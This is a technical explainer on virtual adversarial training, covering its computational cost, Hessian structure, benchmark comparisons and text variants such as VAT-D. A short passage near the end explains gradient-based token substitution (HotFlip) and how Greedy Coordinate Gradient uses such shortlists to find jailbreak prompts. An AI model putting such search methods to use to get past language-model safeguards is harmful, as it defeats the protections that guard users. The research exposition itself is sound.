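A pass is one run through the network, either forward to compute a prediction or backward to compute a gradient. For an input that has a label, the counts are:

| Step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Search for the perturbation | $K$ | $K$ |
| Smoothness penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled loss, using the clean prediction | 0 | 1 |
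| Total | $K+2$ | $K+2$ |

Miyato and colleagues almost always used $K = 1$, since more iterations made almost no difference in their image experiments. This requires three forward and three backward passes, which is three times the computation of ordinary training.

The abstracts of the two papers describe the same computation, with $K = 1$, but count its passes differently. The 2017 abstract says that the gradient of the penalty takes at most two pairs of forward and backward passes. The search takes one pair and the penalty takes the other. The 2015 abstract says "no more than three pairs" because Miyato and colleagues also counted the forward pass for the clean prediction, which an unlabelled input needs because no labelled loss has already provided it. That makes three forward and two backward passes. Neither abstract includes the backward pass for the labelled loss, which is the third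 of the $K+2$ backward passes.

The factor of three assumes that the penalty uses the same inputs as the labelled loss, but in semi-supervised training it usually uses more. For MNIST, Miyato and colleagues computed the labelled loss on 64 images per update and the penalty on 256. Counting one backward pass per image, each update takes 64 passes for the loss and 512 for the penalty. The total of 576 is nine times what the labelled loss alone requires.

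The backward pass that finds the perturbation can take less computation than an ordinary one, because it needs the gradient for the input but not for the parameters. Each input's divergence depends only on its own perturbation, so one backward pass from the sum of the divergences gives the gradient for every input in the batch. With batch normalisation, this independence is only approximate, because values are rescaled using averages over the batch.

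### The structure of the Hessian

The effect of one iteration depends on the eigenvalues of $H$, and these depend on the number of classes. As a function of the perturbed logits $z'$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log p_k - \sum_k p_k z'_k + \log \sum_j e^{z'_j}$$

Its gradient with respect to $z'$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(z') - p$, which is zero when the logits are unperturbed. Its second derivative at that point is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the class probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

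Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of each logit with respect to the input. The chain rule for second derivatives gives

$$H = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J + \sum_k \frac{\partial D}{\partial z'_k} \nabla_x^2 z_k$$

The last sum contains the curvature of the network itself. Each of its terms has a factor $\partial D/\partial z'_k$, which is zero at $r = 0$, so the whole sum vanishes and

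$$H = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J$$

First derivatives of the network are enough to compute the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence exactly. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language models. This matrix is the Fisher information of the prediction with respect to the input.

The formula limits the rank of $H$, which is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. With $C$ classes, the middle matrix is $C \times C$. It sends the vector of all ones to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Its rank is therefore at most $C - 1$, and multiplying by $J$ on both sides cannot raise it. Grementieri and Fioresi prove the same bound. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues of $H$ are non-zero. To second order, perturbing the image along any eigenvector with a zero eigenvalue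 leaves the prediction unchanged.

At most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues of $H$ are non-zero, which explains much of the success of a single iteration. A random start lies almost entirely in the directions with zero eigenvalues, and one multiplication by $H$ removes that part completely, leaving a mixture of at most nine directions. Without the multiplication, the perturbation has a random direction, and its average divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the mean of all 3,072 eigenvalues. Because at most nine are non-zero and none exceeds $\lambda_1$, to second order a random perturbation has on average at most 9/3,072, or 0.3%, of the worst-case effect.

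### Two classes: a worked example

With two classes, $H$ has at most one non-zero eigenvalue. If $w$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, the formula becomes

$$H = p(1-p)\, w w^\top, \qquad Hd = p(1-p)\,(w \cdot d)\, w$$

The result lies along $w$ for any starting vector $d$, so one iteration is exact to second order. This holds for any two-class network, with $w$ computed at the given input.

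Take the model from the start of the section, with $p = 0.7$ and $w = (3, 1)$. Let the radius be $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the random start $d = (0, 1)$. Then $p(1-p) = 0.21$ and

$$H = 0.21 \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.89 & 0.63 \\ 0.63 & 0.21 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Hd = \begin{pmatrix} 0.63 \\ 0.21 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rescaling $Hd$ to length 1 gives $(0.949, 0.316)$, so the perturbation of length 0.1 is $(0.0949, 0.0316)$. For the finite difference with $\xi = 10^{-6}$, the offset raises the logit by $10^{-6}$ and the probability by $0.21 \times 10^{-6}$. The gradient at that offset is $(6.3, 2.1) \times 10^{-7}$, which points in the same direction as $Hd$ and so gives the same perturbation.

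The only non-zero eigenvalue is $0.21 \times 10 = 2.1$, so the second-order penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 2.1 = 0.0105$. The perturbation raises the logit by 0.316 and the probability from 0.7 to 0.762, for an exact divergence of 0.0100. The opposite perturbation, which the algorithm did not return, lowers the probability to 0.630 and is the true worst case, with an exact divergence of 0.0109.

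### The sign of the perturbation

The second-order approximation gives $r$ and $-r$ the same value. As Zhao and colleagues note, an eigenvector determines a line but not which way to move along it, so the random start decides the sign. In the example, a start of $(0, -1)$ would have led to the better perturbation. More iterations would not help, because multiplying by $H$ never changes the sign of the component along $u_1$. Kim and colleagues proved that, for small radii, the exact worst-case perturbation of a logistic model points towards the decision boundary, but the algorithm finds that side only about half the time.

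In the worked example, this reduces the penalty by only 8%. The reduction can be far larger when the radius is large compared with the distance to the boundary. In the logistic model with a weight vector of length 20, a radius of 0.5 and an input at distance 0.25 from the boundary, a perturbation towards the boundary crosses it and has a divergence of 4.9. A perturbation of the same length in the opposite direction has a divergence of 0.06. The second-order approximation gives 0.33 for both.

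The sign also affects the parameter update. Training pulls the perturbed prediction towards the virtual label, which is 0.7 in the worked example. A perturbed prediction of 0.762 is pulled down, and the clean prediction tends to fall towards 0.5 with it because both use the same weights. If the perturbed prediction is 0.630, it is pulled up, and the clean prediction tends to become more confident. The two pulls are similar in size, so with random signs they largely cancel over many updates and mostly add noise.

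Checking the sign of the perturbation takes little computation. Zhao and colleagues flip their perturbation if it fails to raise the loss against the correct label. VAT has no label, but it can compare the divergences at $x + r$ and $x - r$ and keep the perturbation with the larger one. Shadow does this by default, using two extra forward passes. According to its documentation, the original VAT code has no such correction. The check seems worth the extra computation when the radius is large. Another option is to take several gradient steps on the divergence itself and pull the perturbation back whenever it leaves the allowed region. SMART, a later method for fine-tuning language models, uses such projected gradient steps.

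### More classes, and whole vocabularies

With three or more classes, the result of one iteration depends on the starting vector. Suppose a model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and each logit depends on a different input value with slope 1, so that $H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The non-zero eigenvalues are 0.407 and 0.133. If the starting vector has equal components along their two eigenvectors, one iteration gives a perturbation with 94% of the maximum second-order divergence, and two iterations give 99%. When the two largest eigenvalues are close together, power iteration takes longer to separate their eigenvectors, but both directions then give nearly the same divergence.

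With few classes, $u_1$ can also be computed exactly. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a $C \times C$ matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $H$. Its entries are the inner products of the gradients $\nabla_x \log p_k$, weighted by the square roots of the class probabilities. The dominant eigenvector of this matrix gives $u_1$ after one more multiplication. On CIFAR-10, this replaces a 3,072 × 3,072 eigenvalue problem with a 10 × 10 one. But the method needs a gradient for every class, while VAT needs only one in total, and it also leaves the sign of $u_1$ undetermined.

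The derivation also applies when $x$ is the embeddings or hidden states of a text model instead of an image, as long as the output changes smoothly with them. For a sentiment classifier with two labels, $H$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, even if the perturbation covers every embedding in a long document, so one iteration is still exact to second order.

The bound on the rank doesn't help for a model that predicts the next token. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows a rank of up to 29,999, which doesn't restrict the rank when the hidden state has only 768 numbers. One iteration may still work if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, but Miyato and colleagues warned that $K = 1$ might not be enough for every dataset and model.

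Liu and colleagues measured these eigenvalues for perturbations of the final hidden state in LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta. Averaged over 1,000 text passages, the largest eigenvalue made up about 37% of the sum of all eigenvalues, and the ten largest together made up about 65%. It took about 1,000 eigenvalues to approach 100%. The next nine eigenvalues after the largest therefore average about 3% of the sum each, roughly a twelfth of the largest. With this gap, one iteration from a typical starting vector should land fairly close to the dominant eigenvector.

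This is encouraging, but it applies only to the last layer and to a single next-token prediction. For a perturbation of the embeddings, $H$ also includes the Jacobian of every layer in between, which can make the eigenvalues either more equal or less equal. If the penalty sums the divergences at many positions, $H$ is the sum of one matrix per position, and these matrices can have different dominant eigenvectors.

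## What smoothing in the worst direction does, measured on image classifiers

VAT uses an extra forward and backward pass per input to find a direction. Random perturbation training skips the search and applies the same penalty to a random direction, which is equivalent to VAT with $K = 0$ power iterations. Miyato and colleagues compared the two methods in most of their image experiments, which shows how much the search helps.

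### The largest eigenvalue and the sum

For a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in an input space of $I$ dimensions, the second-order approximation with the Hessian $H$ gives

$$\text{worst case: } \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \lambda_1, \qquad \text{random, on average: } \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \cdot \frac{1}{I}\sum_i \lambda_i$$

The squared length of a random unit vector is, on average, split equally among the $I$ eigenvectors, which gives the factor $1/I$. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, derived the same contrast between the largest eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues. Their version has no $1/I$ because they add noise of a fixed size to every input value, so the total length of the noise grows with the dimension.

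In one of their 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues shrank house-number photographs to 768 values each. If $H$ had only one non-zero eigenvalue for such an image, a random perturbation would have on average 1/768 of the worst-case effect, and would need a radius about 28 times as large to match it. With ten classes, $H$ can have up to nine non-zero eigenvalues, so the average fraction is at most 9/768, or 1.2%.

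Raising the random penalty's weight $\alpha$ can make up for this difference in strength. With a single non-zero eigenvalue, the sum of the eigenvalues equals the largest one, so multiplying $\alpha$ by 768 would make the two penalties equal on average. The random penalty would still be noisier, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean for one input and one random direction.

When several eigenvalues are non-zero, the penalties also favour different changes to the model. If the eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 1, lowering the 10 to 9 reduces their sum by as much as lowering a 1 to 0, but only lowering the 10 reduces VAT's penalty.

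A fair comparison therefore has to give random noise a much larger radius or weight than VAT. For MNIST with all labels, Miyato and colleagues searched radii up to 50 for random noise and up to 5 for VAT, which seems reasonable. Their earlier toy experiments were less fair. They trained on 16 points from two half-moons or two circles, embedded in 100 dimensions. Random perturbation training learned a poor boundary for the circles, while VAT worked well on both shapes. But they fixed the weight at 1 and searched radii for random noise only up to 4. With two classes and 100 dimensions, random noise of radius 4 is on average only as strong as VAT with a radius of 0.4, so the penalty may have been too weak, which could explain some of the failure.

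### Benchmark results

The main results of Miyato and colleagues are test error rates in percent:

| Dataset | Labels | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |

For MNIST with all labels, Miyato and colleagues used a network with four hidden layers that received the pixels as a plain list, without information about which ones were neighbours. They tuned each method on 10,000 validation images and averaged ten runs. The error was 1.11% without a smoothness penalty and 0.64% with VAT. Adversarial training with true labels reached 0.71% with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length and 0.79% with a limit on the change per pixel. Random noise achieved more than half of VAT's improvement,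 and Euclidean adversarial training achieved about 85% of it. The gap between Euclidean adversarial training and VAT is about seven test images out of 10,000.

The results on fully labelled CIFAR-10 are similar. A convolutional network with dropout had an error of 6.67%, which random noise lowered to 6.30% and VAT to 5.81%. DenseNet, a much deeper network, had already reached 3.46%, so a better architecture helped more than smoothing did.

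VAT's advantage was largest on MNIST with 100 labels and 58,900 unlabelled images, where its error was a fifth of the error with random noise. Results with random noise varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points against 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 labels, most of the gap disappeared. Some methods built on generative models, which also learn what the inputs look like, did better than VAT with 100 labels, and the best had an error of 0.93%.

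The set-up mattered too. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues reported a test error of 2.33% for VAT with 100 labels, using a two-layer network and a narrower search for the radius. The later 1.36% came from a deeper network with extra noise in its hidden layers, among other changes. Both results also relied on 1,000 labelled validation images to tune the radius, which someone with only 100 labels would not have.

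The SVHN and CIFAR-10 rows of the table are for a small convolutional network. On it, training with VAT gave an error about a fifth lower than training with random noise. A larger network trained with VAT reached an error of 14.18% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and adding the entropy term lowered this to 13.15%. Adding small shifts and horizontal flips of the training images lowered it further to 10.55%, the best result for this task of the methods compared. Miyato and colleagues concluded that the benefits of VAT and image augmentation overlap little.

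Using more than one power iteration did not reduce the error. On the larger network, without the entropy term, the errors for $K = 1$, 2 and 4 were 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%, differences within the variation between runs. The penalty rose sharply from $K = 0$ to $K = 1$ and then levelled off. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second. They may be right, but the results are also consistent with two nearly equal eigenvalues, because one iteration comes close to the worst case then too.

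### Does lower variance explain the advantage?

A random direction changes at every update, while power iteration keeps returning to roughly the same line for a given input and model. VAT's gradients should therefore be less noisy, and this alone could make training more effective. To test the idea, Miyato and colleagues measured the spread of the penalty's gradient relative to its average size:

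$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}[\nabla_\theta \hat{R}]\big)}}{\big\lVert \mathrm{E}[\nabla_\theta \hat{R}] \big\rVert_2}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average penalty on a random batch of training inputs. On MNIST, this ratio was up to three times as large for random noise as for VAT. Averaging $n$ independent gradients divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the comparison used the average gradient from nine random perturbations for each update. It also used the best weight for random noise, $\alpha = 7$, and left VAT at $\alpha = 1$ with a single perturbation.

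At the start of training, the averaged gradients from random perturbation training were no noisier than VAT's, but the resulting model still had a higher error and was less robust to virtual adversarial perturbations. Lower variance therefore can't fully explain VAT's advantage. Miyato and colleagues attribute the rest to the objective, because a model that is much more sensitive in one direction than in others needs smoothing in that direction.

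This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Both methods used a radius of 2, although the benchmark search allowed random noise radii up to 50. At a radius of 2, a random perturbation changes a typical MNIST pixel by only about 0.07, and even with $\alpha = 7$ its second-order penalty is at most 8% as strong as VAT's. A larger radius might have helped, even though a larger weight evidently didn't. The experiment also covered only one fully labelled dataset.

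### Tuning the radius and the weight

The second-order penalty grows with $\epsilon^2$, so at small radii only the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$ matters, and searching over both $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ wastes computation. Miyato and colleagues varied $\alpha$ at radii of 1, 2 and 3 on MNIST, found that $\alpha = 1$ worked best, and recommend tuning the radius $\epsilon$ first. For larger radii, they advise searching for the best combination of the two.

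A useful radius can be large. On CIFAR-10, the radius with the best validation result produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption", whereas the changes in work on adversarial examples are imperceptible. At still larger radii, the perturbed images no longer resembled natural ones and validation performance fell. The network was over-regularised, meaning that it was learning to keep its predictions constant across images it would never encounter.

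Suzuki and Sato measured the effect of VAT's radius on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Raising the radius from 6 to 10 increased the error from 13.68% to 14.31%, but increasing it gradually from 0 to 10 during training reduced the error to 13.26%. They attribute the improvement to smoothing at shorter distances, since VAT with a fixed radius normally tests only perturbations of length exactly $\epsilon$.

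Osada, Ahsan and colleagues argue in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* that VAT's perturbed inputs stay within too small an area around each data point, which seems like the opposite problem. Both problems come from measuring distance in pixels. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it a long way in Euclidean distance without changing its class, while a shorter perturbation in another direction may ruin the image.

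Suzuki and Sato therefore searched for the worst affine transformation, a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing, together with the usual additive perturbation. This lowered VAT's error from 13.68% to 11.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.32% to 3.10% on SVHN. Choosing the same kinds of transformation at random gave 12.71% on CIFAR-10, so allowing these transformations contributed about as much as searching for the worst one. On SVHN, random choice gave 6.06%, which was worse than VAT, so the improvement there depended on the search.

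### What the robustness test measured

Miyato and colleagues also tested whether VAT makes a classifier harder to fool. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, generated virtual adversarial perturbations from each, and tested both networks on all the perturbed images. At perturbation lengths around 1, where the images were corrupted but mostly still recognisable, the VAT-trained network made far fewer errors, including on perturbations generated from the other network. At much larger lengths, the VAT-trained network's predictions changed more often than the ordinary network's. Miyato and colleagues consider this more natural because the original object was no longer visible.

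The test shows that training achieved its immediate aim and that the effect carried over to perturbations computed from another network. But it is little evidence of how the model would fare against a determined attacker. The test used the same approximation as training to compute its perturbations. That approximation leaves their sign to chance, so many of them probably pointed away from the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the correct label can take many small steps that raise the loss, and restart whenever an attempt fails.

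Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, ran this stronger kind of attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 50 steps and up to ten restarts. They did not test VAT, but they trained two of their models with similar methods. One was trained with a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, the quantity that small random noise estimates. It was more robust than undefended networks but less robust than adversarially trained ones, and it was less accurate than both on clean images.

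The other relative was TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the largest divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. This is nearly VAT's objective, the main differences being that TRADES limits the change per pixel and that Helland and VanHoudnos used seven search steps during training. TRADES was the most robust model in their comparison. An objective like VAT's can therefore produce real robustness on images if the search is thorough, but this doesn't show that VAT's single power iteration is enough. When they raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 6 to 10,000, the network became perfectly smooth but useless, because it classified every image as a ship.

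### Later standing in semi-supervised learning

In 2019, Suzuki and Sato reran the comparison by Oliver and colleagues and found that VAT was still the strongest of the established methods. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, VAT with the entropy term had an error of 13.68%. Pseudo-labelling, which trains on the model's own confident predictions, had 14.78%. Mean Teacher, which matches predictions to those of a running average of the model, had 15.77%. Training on the labelled images alone gave 20.35%.

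Methods based on image augmentation then overtook VAT. MixMatch, which trains on blends of images and their labels, beat even Suzuki and Sato's adversarial transformations on CIFAR-10, although Suzuki and Sato point out that MixMatch's evaluation also averaged the model's weights over training. FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered image and, if the prediction is confident enough, trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. FlexMatch adapts the confidence threshold during training. *CGMatch* (2025) reports errors of 5.0% to 5.2% for FlexMatch on CIFAR-10 at three different label counts, and *CalibrateMix* (2025) reports 4.3% to 5.0%. VAT had an error of 13.68% with a network the same size as the one in *CGMatch*. The training procedures differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

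Comparisons that run all the methods in the same set-up show a smaller gap. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on five of the CIFAR-10 classes with 100 labels. VAT came fifth with an accuracy of 71.0%, against 77.0% for FlexMatch and 61.7% for training on labels alone. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels, VAT reached 44.6%, close to the best result of 45.5%. However, FixMatch reached only 61.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly below training on labels alone. This is so far below its usual performance that the set-up probably did not suit it, which makes the ranking somewhat less reliable.

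Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, used a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. With two labels per class, VAT reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for FixMatch, 70.8% for FlexMatch and 71.3% for UDA, another augmentation method. Training on the labels alone gave 64.7%, which suggests that the network was pretrained. Good pretrained features may leave less for heavy augmentation to add, which would explain why the methods' results were so close.

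The difference was larger when Chen and colleagues added similar photographs from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, to the unlabelled data. When these made up 20% of the unlabelled data, VAT's accuracy fell to 62.3%, below training on labels alone. At 80% it fell to 55.8%, while FlexMatch still had 67.0%. FlexMatch ignores images on which the model is unsure, whereas VAT smooths the prediction around every image. Removing high-entropy images before training raised VAT's average accuracy across all proportions of Tiny ImageNet images from 61.8% to 71.5%, the highest of the six methods.

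The kind of foreign data matters, though not consistently. Chen and colleagues found that house numbers did not harm VAT, whereas He and colleagues found that handwritten digits lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.0% to between 56% and 58%. When they instead added all the images of the other five CIFAR-10 classes, VAT's accuracy was 63.9% and FixMatch's fell to 36.5%. Unfiltered data is therefore a real risk for VAT, although VAT is not always the more fragile method.

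VAT is still used where a simple method is enough. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection* (2025) applies it to astronomical images and describes it as easier to train than an autoencoder followed by a classifier, because a single network can learn from the whole training set and adapt its features to the classification. VAT does not run on text without modification, so Chen and colleagues left it out of their experiments on Yelp reviews.

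## Why token indices cannot be perturbed

VAT needs an input that can change by a small amount, but a token index can't. The size of the index number has no meaning, and the embedding lookup that follows has no derivative with respect to the index.

### An index is a label

In "I hate this so much!", the words "hate", "this" and "so" have the token indices 5223, 2023 and 2061. The index of "this" is far closer to that of "so" than to that of "hate", but the distances between indices don't reflect the words' meanings. The *Word embeddings* guide for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, calls such numbering arbitrary.

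A classifier's predictions don't depend on the distances between token indices, so it doesn't matter that 501 is closer to 500 than to 9,000. If a programmer renumbers the vocabulary at random and reorders the columns of the embedding matrix $W_e$ to match, those distances change but the classifier gives the same output for every text. An index of 500.1 also doesn't stand for any token.

One could define an embedding for index 500.1 by blending the two neighbouring embeddings, $0.9\,e_{500} + 0.1\,e_{501}$. The lookup would then have a derivative, but it would only describe a move towards the next token in the vocabulary, and that token is arbitrary because the vocabulary could be numbered in any order.

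### What a programmer sees

Standard software does no such blending. PyTorch's *Embedding*, a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, describes the embedding layer as a simple lookup table that takes integer indices. Here are three attempts to perturb one:

```python
import torch
embedding = torch.nn.Embedding(10, 3)    # 10 tokens, 3 numbers each

embedding(torch.tensor([4.1]))           # look up a fractional index
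# RuntimeError: Expected tensor for argument #1 'indices' to have ... Long, Int

torch.tensor([4], requires_grad=True)    # ask for a gradient at an integer
# RuntimeError: Only Tensors of floating point and complex dtype can require gradients

x = torch.tensor([4.1], requires_grad=True)
embedding(x.round().long()).sum().backward()   # round, then look up
print(x.grad)                            # None
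```

Both error messages appear in questions on PyTorch's user forum, titled *Why doesn't consider FloatTensor for embedding layer?* and *Don't understand why only Tensors of floating point dtype can require gradients*. A reply to the second explains that the definition of a gradient requires a function that is at least locally continuous.

The third attempt is the most misleading because it runs without an error. Backpropagation computes a gradient for the three numbers the embedding table stores for token 4, which is how embeddings learn during training. It stops there, so `x` gets no gradient. Dabbura (2026) explains in *Why Autograd Needs Floats, Not Ints* that PyTorch treats an integer as an address and drops it from the gradient calculation. Even without the conversion to an integer, rounding would block the gradient, because the rounding function has a slope of zero everywhere except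 at its jumps, where the slope is undefined.

### One-hot vectors

The lookup can also be written as multiplication by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other vocabulary item. Multiplying $W_e$ by this vector selects the same column as the index would, and Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that the multiplication is differentiable although the indexing is not. An algorithm could therefore run VAT on one-hot vectors, but the vectors near them pose a problem.

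Two different one-hot vectors differ by 1 in exactly two entries, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, whichever tokens they stand for. A ball around "good" therefore contains no other word until its radius reaches $\sqrt{2}$, when it contains the whole vocabulary. This means no radius can include synonyms such as "terrific" while excluding antonyms such as "bad".

The smaller ball contains fractional vectors, such as one with 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "bad". Its embedding is a mixture of the two words' embeddings, which no text produces. Rounding to the nearest one-hot vector doesn't help, because a vector perturbed by less than $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ rounds back to the original word.

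VAT on one-hot vectors would perturb the embeddings indirectly, since a change $r$ in the one-hot vector changes the embedding by $W_e r$. With 30,000 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers, the values of $r$ that leave the embedding unchanged span at least 29,232 dimensions. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied the perturbation directly to the embeddings, on the grounds that one-hot vectors do not allow infinitesimal changes.

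### Ranking real substitutions by gradient

The gradient with respect to a one-hot vector is still useful for choosing among real tokens. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to attack text classifiers. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ subtracts 1 from entry $a$ of the one-hot vector $o$ and adds 1 to entry $b$, so the loss $J$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial o_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial o_a} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

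where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The formula is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to find the token replacements in a model's written reasoning that would most harm another model trained on that text.

A text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow $100 \times 49{,}999$, or about 5 million, single substitutions. At 1,000 forward passes per second, testing them all would take 83 minutes per text at each training update. The formula instead needs one forward and one backward pass to get $g$ at every position, then one dot product per candidate. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) note in *AutoPrompt* that the dot products take as many multiplications as a language model's output layer, so ranking all the candidates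 takes roughly as much computation as one forward and one backward pass.

There are about 12 trillion ways to make two substitutions at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues handle several changes with a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partial solutions and recomputes the gradients after each change. With $b = 10$ and three changes, this takes about 30 forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every option in the same search would take around 150 million forward passes.

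However, the estimate is linear, so it may be inaccurate when two tokens are far apart in embedding space. Later methods therefore use it only to shortlist candidates. Shin and colleagues search for tokens that prompt a language model to perform a task. They take the 10 or 100 candidates with the best estimates, run a forward pass on each and keep the best. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which finds jailbreak prompts, similarly samples candidates from a shortlist and tests them.

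Cardoso and colleagues tested the GCG shortlist on prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among candidates from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, those that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top, so the ranking is informative. When the candidates came from the model's next-token predictions instead, many successful ones had poor gradient ranks. GCG therefore needs its forward passes. The gradient estimates may be better for a classifier's loss, which usually depends on more than one narrow pattern in the text.

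Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, attribute the inaccuracy to the distance between embeddings. In their search for tokens that make language models malfunction, they consider only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one, then check the best 8 exactly. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) also uses nearby tokens, to approximate an infinitesimal change. But tokens with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning. In a classifier pretrained as a language model, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words fit the same sentences.

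### Virtual adversarial training with real tokens

*Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation* (Park, Kim and Kang, 2021) combined token substitution with VAT in a method called VAT-D. VAT's gradient is zero at the clean input, which makes all 5 million estimates zero, so they had to address this first.

Park and colleagues sharpen the virtual label instead of using VAT's random offset, which would also work on embeddings. They raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale, so with $T = 0.5$, a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.845, 0.155). The clean prediction no longer matches its target, so the gradient is not zero. For the logistic model with $w = (3, 1)$, the gradient is $(0.7 - 0.845)\,w = (-0.43, -0.14)$.

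This gradient points towards the decision boundary. With two classes, it does so for every prediction except exactly (0.5, 0.5), because sharpening leaves that prediction unchanged and makes all others more extreme. VAT-D therefore avoids the random sign of VAT's power iteration. With more classes, the gradient need not follow the direction of greatest curvature, so VAT-D's search is only loosely related to VAT's. As $T$ approaches zero, VAT-D becomes adversarial training with the model's top prediction as the label.

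For each text, VAT-D then works as follows:

1. Compute the clean prediction, sharpen it, and backpropagate the divergence to the embeddings.
2. Choose 25% of the token positions at random.
3. Give the original text to a masked language model such as BERT, and take its 10 most probable tokens for each chosen position.
4. At each position, pick the candidate with the largest $(e_b - e_a) \cdot g$, and make all the replacements at once.
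5. Train the classifier to bring its prediction on the new text closer to the sharpened label. This loss has the same weight as the labelled loss.

For a text of 100 tokens, the method scores 250 substitutions instead of 5 million. It doesn't check these estimated scores with forward passes, and it ignores how the 25 replacements interact. Replacing 25 tokens is also a large perturbation, with a length of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ in the one-hot representation.

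Park and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify texts by topic, with a few labelled examples per class and 20,000 to 70,000 unlabelled texts. They averaged the accuracy, in percent, over five runs:

| Method | AG News, 10 labels per class | AG News, 2,500 | Yahoo! Answers, 10 | Yahoo! Answers, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 79.4 | 91.6 | 58.2 | 73.9 |
| VAT on embeddings | 82.3 | 91.8 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
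| Random choice among the 10 candidates | 83.8 | 91.8 | 63.2 | 73.8 |
| VAT-D | 86.2 | 92.3 | 65.3 | 74.1 |

With 10 labels per class, VAT-D beat VAT on embeddings by about three to four points. Choosing randomly among the masked language model's candidates produced about two thirds of VAT-D's improvement over labelled data alone, and the adversarial choice added the remaining 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 2,500 labels per class, the methods hardly differed. The sharpened label may also have contributed to the improvement, because it makes predictions more confident, much as the entropy term does. It can't explain VAT-D's lead over the other methods that use unlabelled data, because Park and colleagues sharpened the labels for those too.

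They also tested VAT-D on ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool strong language models. The model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. After training on ANLI and three similar datasets, RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, reached a test accuracy of 49.7% without VAT-D and 57.4% with it. SMART, which perturbs embeddings, reached 57.1%. When trained on ANLI alone, the model scored 57.9% with VAT-D and 56.9% with SMART. The comparison figures come from earlier papers, so a gap of one point or less could reflect other differences in training. The questions were also fixed in advance, so the test measures accuracy on hard examples but doesn't show how VAT-D would perform against someone attacking the trained model.

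Training with VAT-D took about 2.5 times as long as standard training, compared with about 1.7 times for simpler ways of altering the text, such as translating it into another language and back. The count of passes put VAT with one power iteration at about three times the compute of standard training, so using real tokens need not take more compute than continuous perturbations, provided the search is as crude as VAT-D's. A search that tested its candidates would take much more.

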